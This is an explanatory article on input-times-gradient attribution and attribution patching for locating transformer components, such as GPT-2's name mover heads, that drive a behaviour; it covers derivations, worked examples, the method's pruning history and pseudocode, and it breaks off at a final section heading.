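# Input-times-gradient attribution for locating model components that drive a behaviour

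## What is a component, and what does it mean for one to drive a behaviour?

Input-times-gradient attribution estimates how much each part of a neural network contributes to something the network does. It is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. In a language model, the parts are typically attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons. For each part, the method takes the list of numbers the part outputs on a given prompt and the gradient, which lists how fast a chosen measure of behaviour changes as each of those numbers changes. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. One backward pass, the same calculation that supplies gradients during training, yields the gradients for every part at once. The score estimates the effect of removing the part, which one could measure directly, but far more slowly, by running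 the model again without it.

### How a transformer adds up its parts

Nearly all current language models are decoder-only transformers. Such a model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. It first turns each token in the sequence into a vector, called an embedding. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use as a test bed, this vector has 768 entries. The embeddings then pass through twelve layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, here a bank of neurons). The attention part has twelve heads that carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and the MLP works on one position at a time.

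None of these layers overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The sum divides further. Textbooks usually present an attention layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but cutting that matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same vector as a sum of separate head outputs. MLP layers divide in a similar way: Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons, each contributing its activation times a fixed vector. So at the last token position the final residual stream is

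$$r = e + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l ,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Some models add constant bias vectors as well.

A *component* is a part of the model whose output we can alter separately. It can be any term in this sum or a smaller piece of one, depending on how finely we choose to divide the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes may be whole layers, heads or neurons, often at a single token position. They also count as nodes the query and key vectors that a head uses to compute where to attend, although these vectors are not themselves added to the residual stream.

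Before the model reads off its prediction, it normalises the final residual stream. In GPT-2 the operation is LayerNorm:

$$\mathrm{LN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)} + \beta, \qquad \mu(r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} r_i, \qquad \sigma(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl(r_i - \mu(r)\bigr)^2} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, $\mu$ is their mean, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which is the LayerNorm scale. The weight $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The scale depends on all of $r$, so if one component writes a larger vector, $\sigma$ will usually grow and everything else in the stream will shrink. This dependence causes problems for gradients later on.

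Newer models mostly use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that omits the mean subtraction and the bias, and divides by the root mean square of the entries. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed it on the hypothesis that re-centring is unnecessary, and reported comparable performance with running times 7% to 64% shorter. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), the LLaMA family and most other open-weight language models released after 2023 use it, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Leaving $\gamma$ and $\beta$ aside, LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to a vector after subtracting its mean, which is how *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) writes it. Both therefore divide by a scale that depends on the input.

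The last step applies the *unembedding*, a matrix with one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The dot product of $w_t$ with the normalised stream is the token's *logit*, its raw score. A softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities.

### Mary minus John

To take the gradient of a behaviour, we first have to express it as a single number. The main example in *Attribution Patching* (Nanda) is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent reader expects to continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made it a standard test case by tracing GPT-2 small's performance on it to 26 attention heads. These include name mover heads, which attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy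 it to the output, and negative name movers, which make "Mary" a less likely output.

The usual metric for this task is the *logit difference*:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(r) .$$

The softmax divides both names' exponentiated logits by the same total, so $m$ is also the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because the model also gave probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy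 of 79.7%. This is compatible with the 99.3%, which concerns only the order of the two names.

One reason to use the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" rather than the probability of "Mary" is that the probability also reflects components that play no part in choosing between the two names. Suppose that a head raises the logits of all names equally. It raises the probability of "Mary" by helping the model predict that a name comes next, but it doesn't affect the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023) prefer the logit difference for this reason in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Probabilities also respond unevenly to changes in logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but one of 98% only to 99.7%. The problem is worse near zero, where a component that works against the right answer can barely lower its probability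 further. For example, in Zhang and Nanda's IOI runs where the right name had an average probability of 0.03, the probability metric missed one of the two negative name movers, while the logit difference detected both.

The logit difference rises just as much when John's logit falls as when Mary's rises, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well. Not all of the difference comes from components. Nanda reports that the bias of the final LayerNorm alone favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, while the total difference is about 3 in favour of "Mary". Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this constant.

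### Intervening on a component

To say that a head drives the preference for Mary is to make a causal claim: had the head's output been different, the preference would have been different too. A correlation between the two would not be enough. But a neural network has the convenient property that one can carry out the experiment. One runs the model on the prompt, overwrites the output $a_c$ of component $c$ with some other value $a'_c$, lets the rest of the model compute as usual, and records the change in the metric:

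$$\Delta_c = m\bigl(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_c \leftarrow a'_c)\bigr) - m(x) .$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and "do" is standard notation in causal inference for setting a variable by outside intervention. A negative $\Delta_c$ means the component's actual output supports "Mary" more than the replacement does.

The result depends on the replacement value, called the *baseline*. *Zero ablation* sets $a'_c = 0$. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a roughly constant offset, so zero is an arbitrary and sometimes disruptive value, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice. They instead used *mean ablation*, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference sentences kept the grammar of the IOI sentences but contained three unrelated names, as when Alice and Bob go to the store and Carol gives something away. The average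 over these sentences still indicates that a name is present, but not which name it is or whether it occurred twice. *Resample ablation* takes the value from another single prompt. A single prompt can be unrepresentative, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement.

*Activation patching* is the same operation with a carefully chosen prompt as the source. For the running example, Nanda's contrasting prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is "John". Only one word differs, so any component whose replacement changes the metric must carry information that depends on that word. One can copy outputs from the contrasting run into the original to see what breaks the answer, or from the original into the contrasting run to see what restores it. These experiments can give different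 results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one in the original run changes nothing, while restoring one in the contrasting run fully recovers the answer.

The choice of contrast can determine which heads patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second mention of the repeated name, as in the pair above, patching with the logit difference found only one of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, almost every variant of the technique found all three. Both results are correct, because the first contrast tests for components that register who is giving the bag, while the second tests for components that handle the names themselves. A claim that a head drives a behaviour is therefore incomplete without the metric and the baseline.

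### Direct and total effects

Suppose head A is in an early layer and component B is in a later one. A can affect the metric M by two paths. One is direct, because whatever A writes stays in the residual stream until the end. The other goes through B, which takes the residual stream as its input and also affects M. The *total effect* of changing A is the change in M when B can change as a result. The *direct effect* is the change in M when B is held at its value from the original run, so that only the direct path is active.

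The direct and total effects can differ a good deal, even in sign. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also lowers the risk indirectly, by preventing pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. In a made-up transformer example, head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head B responds to A's output by subtracting 1.5. Ignoring the normalisation, setting A to zero has a direct effect of −2, but it also removes B's subtraction, so the total effect is only −0.5.

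In a real transformer, B stands for every later layer, and the direct effect passes only through the final normalisation and the unembedding. McGrath and colleagues computed a layer's direct effect by holding the normalisation scale at its original value and multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding. They compared this with the total effect, measured by ablation, for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on prompts that ask for facts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also disturbs whatever depends on the layer. Outside the late layers, the two measures correlated poorly. This happened because later layers changed their outputs in ways that counteracted the ablation. Some authors define "direct" differently. For example, Wang and colleagues let a head's direct effect run through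 later MLPs and exclude only the paths through other attention heads.

### The cost of measuring, and a cheap substitute

Measuring $\Delta_c$ takes one forward pass for each component on each prompt. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. But treating each head separately at each of the example prompt's 14 tokens takes 2,016 passes, and doing the same for the model's neurons, 3,072 in each of the 12 layers, takes more than half a million. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B. A reliable average requires repeating the measurements on many prompts.

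The gradient offers a way round this. Instead of overwriting each output in turn, one runs the model once, runs the backward pass once, and computes for every component

$$s_c = a_c \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c} .$$

This is the *input-times-gradient score*. If a component's output had just two entries, 2 and −1, with gradients 0.5 and 0.25, its score would be $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and the prediction would be that zeroing the component lowers the logit difference by 0.75. For a baseline other than zero one multiplies the gradient by the change in the output:

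$$\Delta_c \approx (a'_c - a_c) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c} .$$

When $a'_c$ comes from a contrasting prompt, this is called *attribution patching*, and it needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. Nanda estimates that, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the larger GPT-2 XL, it is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one by one. Both formulas estimate the total effect rather than the direct one, because the backward pass runs through all the later layers. They assume that the metric changes linearly as the output moves from its actual value to the baseline.

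## Why does an activation multiplied by its gradient approximate the effect of removing the component?

If we hold the prompt and the weights fixed and vary only one component's output, the metric is a function $f$ of that output, where $f$ includes everything that later layers do with it. An ordinary run gives $f(a)$, where $a$ is the component's actual output, and zero ablation gives $f(0)$. The effect of removing the component is the drop $f(a) - f(0)$, which the gradient lets us estimate without computing $f(0)$.

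### Following the tangent to zero

Suppose first that the output is a single number, such as a neuron's activation. Close to $a$, the graph of $f$ is nearly the same as its tangent line, which has slope $f'(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion follows that line all the way to zero:

$$f(0) \approx f(a) + (0 - a)\,f'(a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(a) - f(0) \approx a\,f'(a) .$$

The right-hand side is the input-times-gradient score. For a smooth function there is also an exact expression for the error. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used the same expansion to decide which parts of an image classifier to delete, and they write out the remainder that it omits. In the present notation,

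$$f(a) - f(0) = a\,f'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 f''(\xi)$$

for some point $\xi$ between 0 and $a$. The error therefore grows with the curvature of $f$ and with the square of the distance to zero.

For example, let $f(a) = 2a + 0.5a^2$, and suppose the component's actual output is $a = 1$. The slope is $f'(a) = 2 + a$, which is 3 at $a = 1$, so the score is $1 \times 3 = 3$. The true effect of removal is $f(1) - f(0) = 2.5$. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so the second-order term is 0.5, which accounts for the whole gap. The score is too high because it uses a slope of 3 throughout, while the actual slope falls from 3 to 2 as $a$ goes to 0.

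Molchanov and colleagues ignore the remainder mainly because calculating it takes a lot of computation. They also argue that it tends to be smaller in networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so its graph is two straight lines with no curvature except at the corner where they meet. But the corner can cause a large error. Let $f(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, with $a = 3$. The slope at 3 is 1, so the score is $3 \times 1 = 3$, but the true effect is $f(3) - f(0) = 2$. The score is 50% too high, even though the second derivative at $a = 3$ is zero, because the function is flat below $a = 1$ and this can't be detected from measurements at $a = 3$.

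Most components output a vector, and the argument carries over if we imagine a dial $t$ that scales the whole vector. At $t = 1$ the component works normally, and at $t = 0$ it is absent. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(t a)\Big|_{t=1} = a \cdot \nabla f(a) ,$$

which is again the score. So the score takes the effect of turning the component down very slightly and extrapolates to turning it off. In the quadratic example, a reduction of 1% lowers $f$ by 0.02995, and a hundred times that is almost exactly 3.

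### Replacing zero with another value

Nothing in the derivation requires the endpoint to be zero. For any baseline $a'$,

$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla f(a) ,$$

which is the attribution-patching formula when $a'$ comes from a contrasting prompt. The sign needs some care. The left-hand side is the change $\Delta_c$, and with $a' = 0$ the right-hand side becomes $-a \cdot \nabla f(a)$, or minus the score. When the metric is the logit difference, a helpful component therefore has a positive score and a negative predicted $\Delta_c$. If the metric is a loss, where lower is better, both signs are reversed.

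These conventions are easy to mix up. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines the effect of a patch as the patched value minus the unpatched one, but its linear estimate uses the unpatched activation minus the patched one. As written, the estimate has the opposite sign to the effect it approximates.

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the replacement, since the tangent line starts there. Kramár and colleagues insert values from the contrasting prompt into the original run, so they take the gradient on the original prompt. Nanda mainly describes the reverse experiment, which inserts values from the original prompt into the contrasting run. He takes the gradient on the contrasting prompt and multiplies it by the original activation minus the contrasting one. Both approaches are valid, but their estimates can differ even when the true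 effects are equal and opposite. In the ReLU example, moving from 3 to 0 has a predicted effect of −3 and a true effect of −2. Moving from 0 to 3 has a true effect of +2, but the predicted effect is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. In the quadratic example, the estimate is 3 in one direction and 2 in the other, while the true value is 2.5. Methods such as integrated gradients reduce these errors by averaging gradients at points between the two values.

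A closer baseline makes the approximation better. If we replace the output of 1 in the quadratic example with 0.8 instead of 0, the estimated drop is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ and the true drop is 0.58. The distance shrinks by a factor of 5 and the error by a factor of 25, from 0.5 to 0.02. This is one reason to expect attribution patching to work well when the two prompts differ in a single word, since many components will have similar outputs on both.

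Moving the baseline from zero to $a'$ doesn't require a new backward pass, because the gradient at the actual output stays the same. The estimated drop changes from $a \cdot \nabla f(a)$ to $a \cdot \nabla f(a) - a' \cdot \nabla f(a)$. However, the ranking of components can change completely. If a head contributes the same vector on both prompts, its zero-baseline score could be 5 while its attribution-patching score is zero. Both scores can be correct, since deleting the head might well lower the metric by 5, while swapping its output for an identical one does nothing. An accurate estimate therefore doesn't show that zero is a sensible baseline.

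### When the product is exact

The simplest case where the estimate is exact is a linear function plus a constant, $f(a) = w \cdot a + b$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the function equals its tangent line and the estimate is correct for every baseline.

With a baseline of zero, the product is also exact for some functions that bend. A function is homogeneous of degree one if scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so that $f(ta) = t f(a)$. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property. If we double its input, every neuron's input doubles too, no neuron crosses its corner, and the output doubles. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and setting $t = 1$ gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions:

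$$a \cdot \nabla f(a) = f(a) .$$

Since $f(0) = 0$ for such a network, the score equals the true effect of setting the whole input to zero, provided the input doesn't lie on a corner.

The words "whole input" matter here. Consider two components with outputs $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and let

$$f(a_1, a_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 2a_2) .$$

The value of $f$ is $4 + 1 = 5$ and its gradient is $(2, -1)$. The two scores are therefore 6 and −1, and they add up to 5, as Euler's theorem requires. But if we remove only the first component, $f$ falls from 5 to 1, a drop of 4, while that component's score is 6. The two differ because the second component remains and acts like a bias. In a transformer, the embedding and all the other components act like a bias in the same way whenever we remove a single head. Even a transformer made entirely of bias-free ReLU layers would not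 generally give exact scores for individual heads.

Actual biases have the same effect. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$ we can treat the −1 as a second input with its own score. At $a = 3$ the scores are 3 for $a$ and −1 for the bias, which add up to the output of 2. This is a correct way to divide up the output, but removing $a$ lowers the output by 2, not 3, because the neuron turns off and the bias no longer subtracts anything. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes the related criticism that multiplying gradients by inputs can place misleading importance on bias terms.

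Real language models are further from the cases where the approximation is exact. Nanda counts five sources of nonlinearity in a transformer: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, the activation functions of MLP neurons, the multiplication of attention weights by the values they carry, the normalisation, and the final softmax over the vocabulary. Using the logit difference as the metric removes the final softmax. Multiplying weights by values adds no error if only one of the two changes, because a product is linear in each factor separately. The attention softmax, the MLP activation functions and the normalisation are still nonlinear.

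### Which scores can we add?

All heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream at the same place. The metric therefore has the same gradient $g$ with respect to each head's output, and

$$\Bigl(\sum_h a_h\Bigr) \cdot g = \sum_h a_h \cdot g .$$

The left-hand side is the score of the layer's combined output, and the right-hand side is the sum of the heads' scores. If the layer also adds a constant bias vector, the sum must include that vector's score. Similarly, the scores of an MLP's neurons add up to the score of the MLP, and a head's scores at each token position add up to its score over the whole prompt. So we can compute scores for the smallest pieces and add them up later in any groups we like.

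The true effects need not add up in this way. Suppose a later component multiplies the signals it receives from two heads in the same layer, so that $f = a_1 a_2$, with $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$. Each head has a score of 6, and removing either one lowers $f$ by exactly 6. The estimated effect of removing both is 12, but the true effect is still only 6, because a first-order expansion leaves out interactions.

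Adding scores across layers causes a different problem, even in a completely linear model. In the earlier example, head A adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head B responds by subtracting 1.5. If B's response is proportional to A's output and nothing else affects the metric, the metric is 0.5. A's score is also 0.5, since the gradient includes the path through B, and B's score is −1.5. The scores sum to −1, which has the wrong sign. Each score correctly predicts the effect of removing that head alone, but the path from A through B to the logits counts in both scores. A longer path counts once for every component on it. The sum of all the head scores in a model is therefore not a breakdown of its logit difference.

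One can avoid counting paths twice by dividing up what arrives at a single point in the network. Nanda does this at the input to a later component. He multiplies the change in an earlier component's output by the gradient at that input, which counts only the influence that passes through the later component. Everything in the input comes from the embedding or an earlier component, so their scores add up to the score of the whole input, provided one treats the normalisation in between as linear.

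### Why the gradient alone is not enough

The gradient measures sensitivity, so it is useful for finding where a small push would have a large effect, but it doesn't measure how much a component contributes on the present prompt. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.01 and a gradient of 50, while another has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 1. The first has a much larger gradient, but their scores (activation times gradient) are 0.5 and 4, so removing the second should have eight times the effect. A neuron with an activation of zero may also have a large gradient, but its score is zero, which is correct because zeroing it changes nothing.

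For a vector, direction also matters. The length of the gradient measures how strongly the metric responds to a change in the direction that increases it fastest, whether or not the component writes anything in that direction. The dot product uses only the part of the output that lies along the gradient. It is positive if the output pushes the metric up, negative if it pushes it down, and zero if the two vectors are perpendicular.

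The gradient also depends on arbitrary choices of scale. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. The neuron's activation doubles and its gradient halves, so their product stays the same, but a ranking of neurons by gradient can change. For input tokens, Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution call the size of the gradient "saliency" and list the product as a separate method.

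### From pruning to interpretability

Mozer and Smolensky proposed this score in *Skeletonization* in the late 1980s, long before transformers, as a way to trim small networks, partly to make them easier to understand. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly took a separate pass through the training set for each unit, so they attached an imaginary gate $\alpha$ to each unit's output and approximated the relevance by $-\partial E/\partial\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$, where $E$ is the error. This gate is the dial $t$ from the derivation above. Its value stays at 1, so the network needs no extra parameters. Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999) lists the technique under "sensitivity calculation methods", but the sensitivity is to the gate rather than to the unit's output, which is why the gradient is multiplied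 by the output.

One of Mozer and Smolensky's tests used four inputs, of which only the first was necessary, although two of the others correlated with the right answer. The network's weights followed the correlations, at 3.15 for the first input and 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01 for the others. The estimated relevance was 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for the others, so it identified the necessary input much more clearly than the weights did. But the measured relevance of that input was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate, probably because the trained output unit was on the flat part of its sigmoid, where gradients are small. The estimate was good enough for deciding what to trim, but not for predicting how much damage trimming would do.

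They also found that the choice of error function could reverse the ranking. In another network, one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and a second handled the one exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033. The slope of the squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target, so the 15 cases the network had already learned well added little to the scores.

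Molchanov and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they applied the idea to feature maps in image networks. Once a network is well trained, its average loss is close to a minimum, and the product of activation and gradient averages about zero over the data. Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier pruning method, therefore dropped the first-order term and used second derivatives. Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term but took its absolute value on each example before averaging. If the products follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, which still separates feature maps that matter from those that don't. In their implementation, Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long as the first-order method, though they note that a better implementation might be only 50% slower.

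Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the score to attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable and took the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask, which by the chain rule equals the dot product of the head's output and its gradient. They too averaged absolute values. Starting with the lowest-scoring heads, they could remove about 20% of the heads in a translation model and 40% of those in BERT, a language model from Google, without a noticeable loss of performance. This order worked better than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. That doesn't show that the estimate is more accurate than the measurement, because they measured translation quality and classification accuracy rather than the loss, and because the effect of removing many heads together can differ from the sum of their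 separate effects. The score is still used for pruning. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention, on the grounds that heads with very different attention patterns can have similar scores if their outputs are comparable.

Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents a head that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest from averaging out to zero. But it also makes a name mover head look the same as a negative name mover, so researchers who want to know what a head does on a particular prompt usually keep the sign.

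Meanwhile, researchers explaining individual predictions had arrived at the same product for a network's inputs. In *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar and colleagues reported that multiplying the gradient by the input gave much better saliency maps than the gradient alone, and they described the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. They also noted that the product can miss information, because a ReLU that isn't firing has a gradient of zero even though its inactivity may be informative. Their method, DeepLIFT, instead compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

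Nanda's attribution patching, which he developed at Anthropic in early 2022, scores internal components, as the pruning methods do, and compares them with their values on another input, as DeepLIFT does. He designed it to approximate activation patching, and wrote that he knew of no earlier work using gradients for that purpose. He also tried a version with only one prompt, which multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient to estimate the effect of setting that weight to zero. He noted that this version also picks up connections that help the model predict that some name should come next, which a contrasting prompt would cancel out. Kramár and colleagues later credited the Taylor estimate to both the pruning literature and Nanda.

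## How are the scores computed on a real model?

Every deep-learning library can compute gradients automatically, since training depends on them, so the scores take little extra code. For GPT-2 small and the running example, the procedure is:

```
tokens = tokenize("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to")
logits, act = forward(model, tokens, track_gradients=True)
m = logits[last, " Mary"] - logits[last, " John"]
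grad = gradient(m, act)                     # one backward pass
for each component c:
    score[c] = sum(act[c] * grad[c], over=hidden_dimension)
```

The forward pass has to keep each component's output in the computation graph, the record of operations that the backward pass retraces. Libraries normally discard the gradients of intermediate results after using them. In PyTorch, one can either set these gradients to be retained or save them with a hook, a small function that runs when the computation reaches a given point. The metric uses the logits at the last position because the logits at each position score the next token. The space in " Mary" matters because GPT-2 has different tokens for the name with and without it.

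Each head's output is a 14 × 768 array, with one row per token, and its gradient has the same shape. Summing the products over the 768 entries leaves one score per head per position. The version with a contrasting prompt needs one more forward pass, without gradients:

```
other = forward(model, contrast_tokens).activations
logits, act = forward(model, tokens, track_gradients=True)
m = logits[last, " Mary"] - logits[last, " John"]
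grad = gradient(m, act)
for each component c:
    delta[c] = sum((other[c] - act[c]) * grad[c], over=hidden_dimension)
```

Here `delta` is the predicted change in the logit difference. For a mean baseline, `other` would hold averages computed beforehand.

To process several prompts at once, we can sum their metrics and run a single backward pass. The prompts in a batch don't affect each other, so each activation still gets the gradient of its own prompt's metric. If we average the metrics instead, every score is divided by the batch size.

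### Counting the passes

Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for GPT-2 XL by counting passes. The model has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which uses about as much compute as two more forward passes, for a total of about four. The multiplications at the end add almost no compute. The same count for the model's 307,200 neurons gives a speed-up of about 7.7 million.

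Nanda calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because one can patch more efficiently. For example, one could patch each head at all positions together, then examine individual positions only for the heads that matter. The first step takes 1,200 passes, so the gradient's advantage over that step is only 300-fold.

Checking the results takes additional passes. Kramár and colleagues work down the list in order of absolute score and actually patch each component, which takes one pass per component. Doing this for the top 100 heads and positions in Nanda's example would bring the total to about 104 passes, still over 1,000 times fewer than 120,000. This catches components that score too high, but misses important components with low scores because they are too far down the list to be patched. Both Nanda and Kramár and colleagues regard these misses as the more serious errors.

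### Where to read off a component's output

A head in GPT-2 small first computes a vector $z$ with 64 entries, then multiplies it by an output matrix $W$ to get the 768 entries it adds to the residual stream. It makes no difference which of the two we score. If $g$ is the gradient at the residual stream, the gradient at $z$ is $W^\top g$, and

$$z \cdot (W^\top g) = (Wz) \cdot g .$$

Kramár and colleagues use the shorter vector, which in GPT-2 small takes a twelfth of the memory.

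For neurons, the choice does matter. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on the original prompt and 2 on the contrasting one, and each unit of its output raises the metric by 1. Patching changes the output from 0 to 2, so the metric rises by 2. If we score the neuron after the ReLU, the estimate is $(2 - 0) \times 1 = 2$, which is correct. If we score it before the ReLU, the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. The intervention is the same in both cases, but only the second estimate approximates the ReLU. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the nonlinearity. Many newer models, including the LLaMA family, have gated MLPs, which multiply each neuron's activation by a second signal. In these models, it is best to score the value after the multiplication.

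Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also score the latents of *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, write the operation as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}} ,$$

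where $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. Latent $f$ has activation $h_f$ and a fixed direction $v_f$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Its contribution to the reconstruction is $h_f v_f$, so its score is $h_f\,(v_f \cdot g)$. One backward pass through the original model supplies $g$, and with it the scores of every latent in the dictionary. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the scores only add up to the score of $x$ if we also count the bias and the leftover error $x - \hat{x}$.

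Most SAE latents are inactive on any given token, so their scores are zero when the baseline is zero. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with 10 to 20 active latents per token for a layer of 500 neurons. With so few candidates, patching them one by one may be practical, which reduces the need for a gradient estimate.

It is also possible to score the connection between two components. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula that their software library, CircuitKIT, uses for this:

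$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} ,$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of the earlier component on the original and contrasting prompts, and $x_v$ is the input to the later one. The formula subtracts the contrasting value from the original, so a positive score predicts that patching will lower the metric.

The remaining choice is whether to keep a separate score for each position or sum them. A per-position score estimates the effect of replacing a head's output at that token only, while the sum estimates the effect of replacing it at every token. A head that adds 2 through one token and subtracts 2 through another gets a summed score of zero. Taking absolute values before summing prevents this cancellation, but the result no longer estimates the effect of any single intervention. On the Mary and John task, the choice made little difference to how well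 Nanda's scores matched patching, because most heads act mainly at one position.

### Which metric to differentiate, and how to average

The logit difference needs a specific wrong answer, which some tasks don't have. The usual alternative is the log-probability of the right answer, or the loss, which is the same number with the opposite sign. If $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, the derivative of $\log p_{\text{Mary}}$ is $1 - p_{\text{Mary}}$ with respect to Mary's logit and $-p_t$ with respect to the logit of any other token. At the average probability of 49% for the right name, a head's effect on Mary's logit is multiplied by about a half, and the rest of its score depends on its effect on all the other likely tokens. If the probability of "Mary" is 98%, the derivative for Mary's logit is only 0.02 and all the scores shrink.

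Kramár and colleagues nevertheless use the loss for their main results. They acknowledge that the logit difference might suit a linear estimate better because it is linear in the logits, but object that it depends on a wrong answer that may not be meaningful when several continuations are plausible.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, is a riskier choice. People often use it to measure how much a patch changes the model's whole output. But if we measure the divergence from the model's own unpatched output, it is zero before we patch anything, which is its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so every first-order estimate is zero. In practice, rounding errors would leave tiny nonzero estimates, which code could still sort into a meaningless ranking. This problem doesn't arise if we patch into the contrasting run and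 measure the divergence from the original run's output, which is how Zhang and Nanda define the metric for real patching.

Zhang and Nanda also divide each change in the logit difference by the gap between the two unpatched runs. If the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the contrasting one, the gap is 6, so a head that restores 1.5 gets a value of 0.25. This makes results comparable across tasks, but it greatly inflates small effects when the two runs give nearly the same logit difference.

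Averaging over many prompts can keep the sign of each score or, as in the pruning studies, discard it. Kramár and colleagues do both. They define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but they rank components by the average of the absolute estimates. A head whose effects cancel out across prompts would therefore rank high despite having a true contribution of zero. They accept this because averaging signed estimates could hide a component that matters.

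### Errors that still produce plausible numbers

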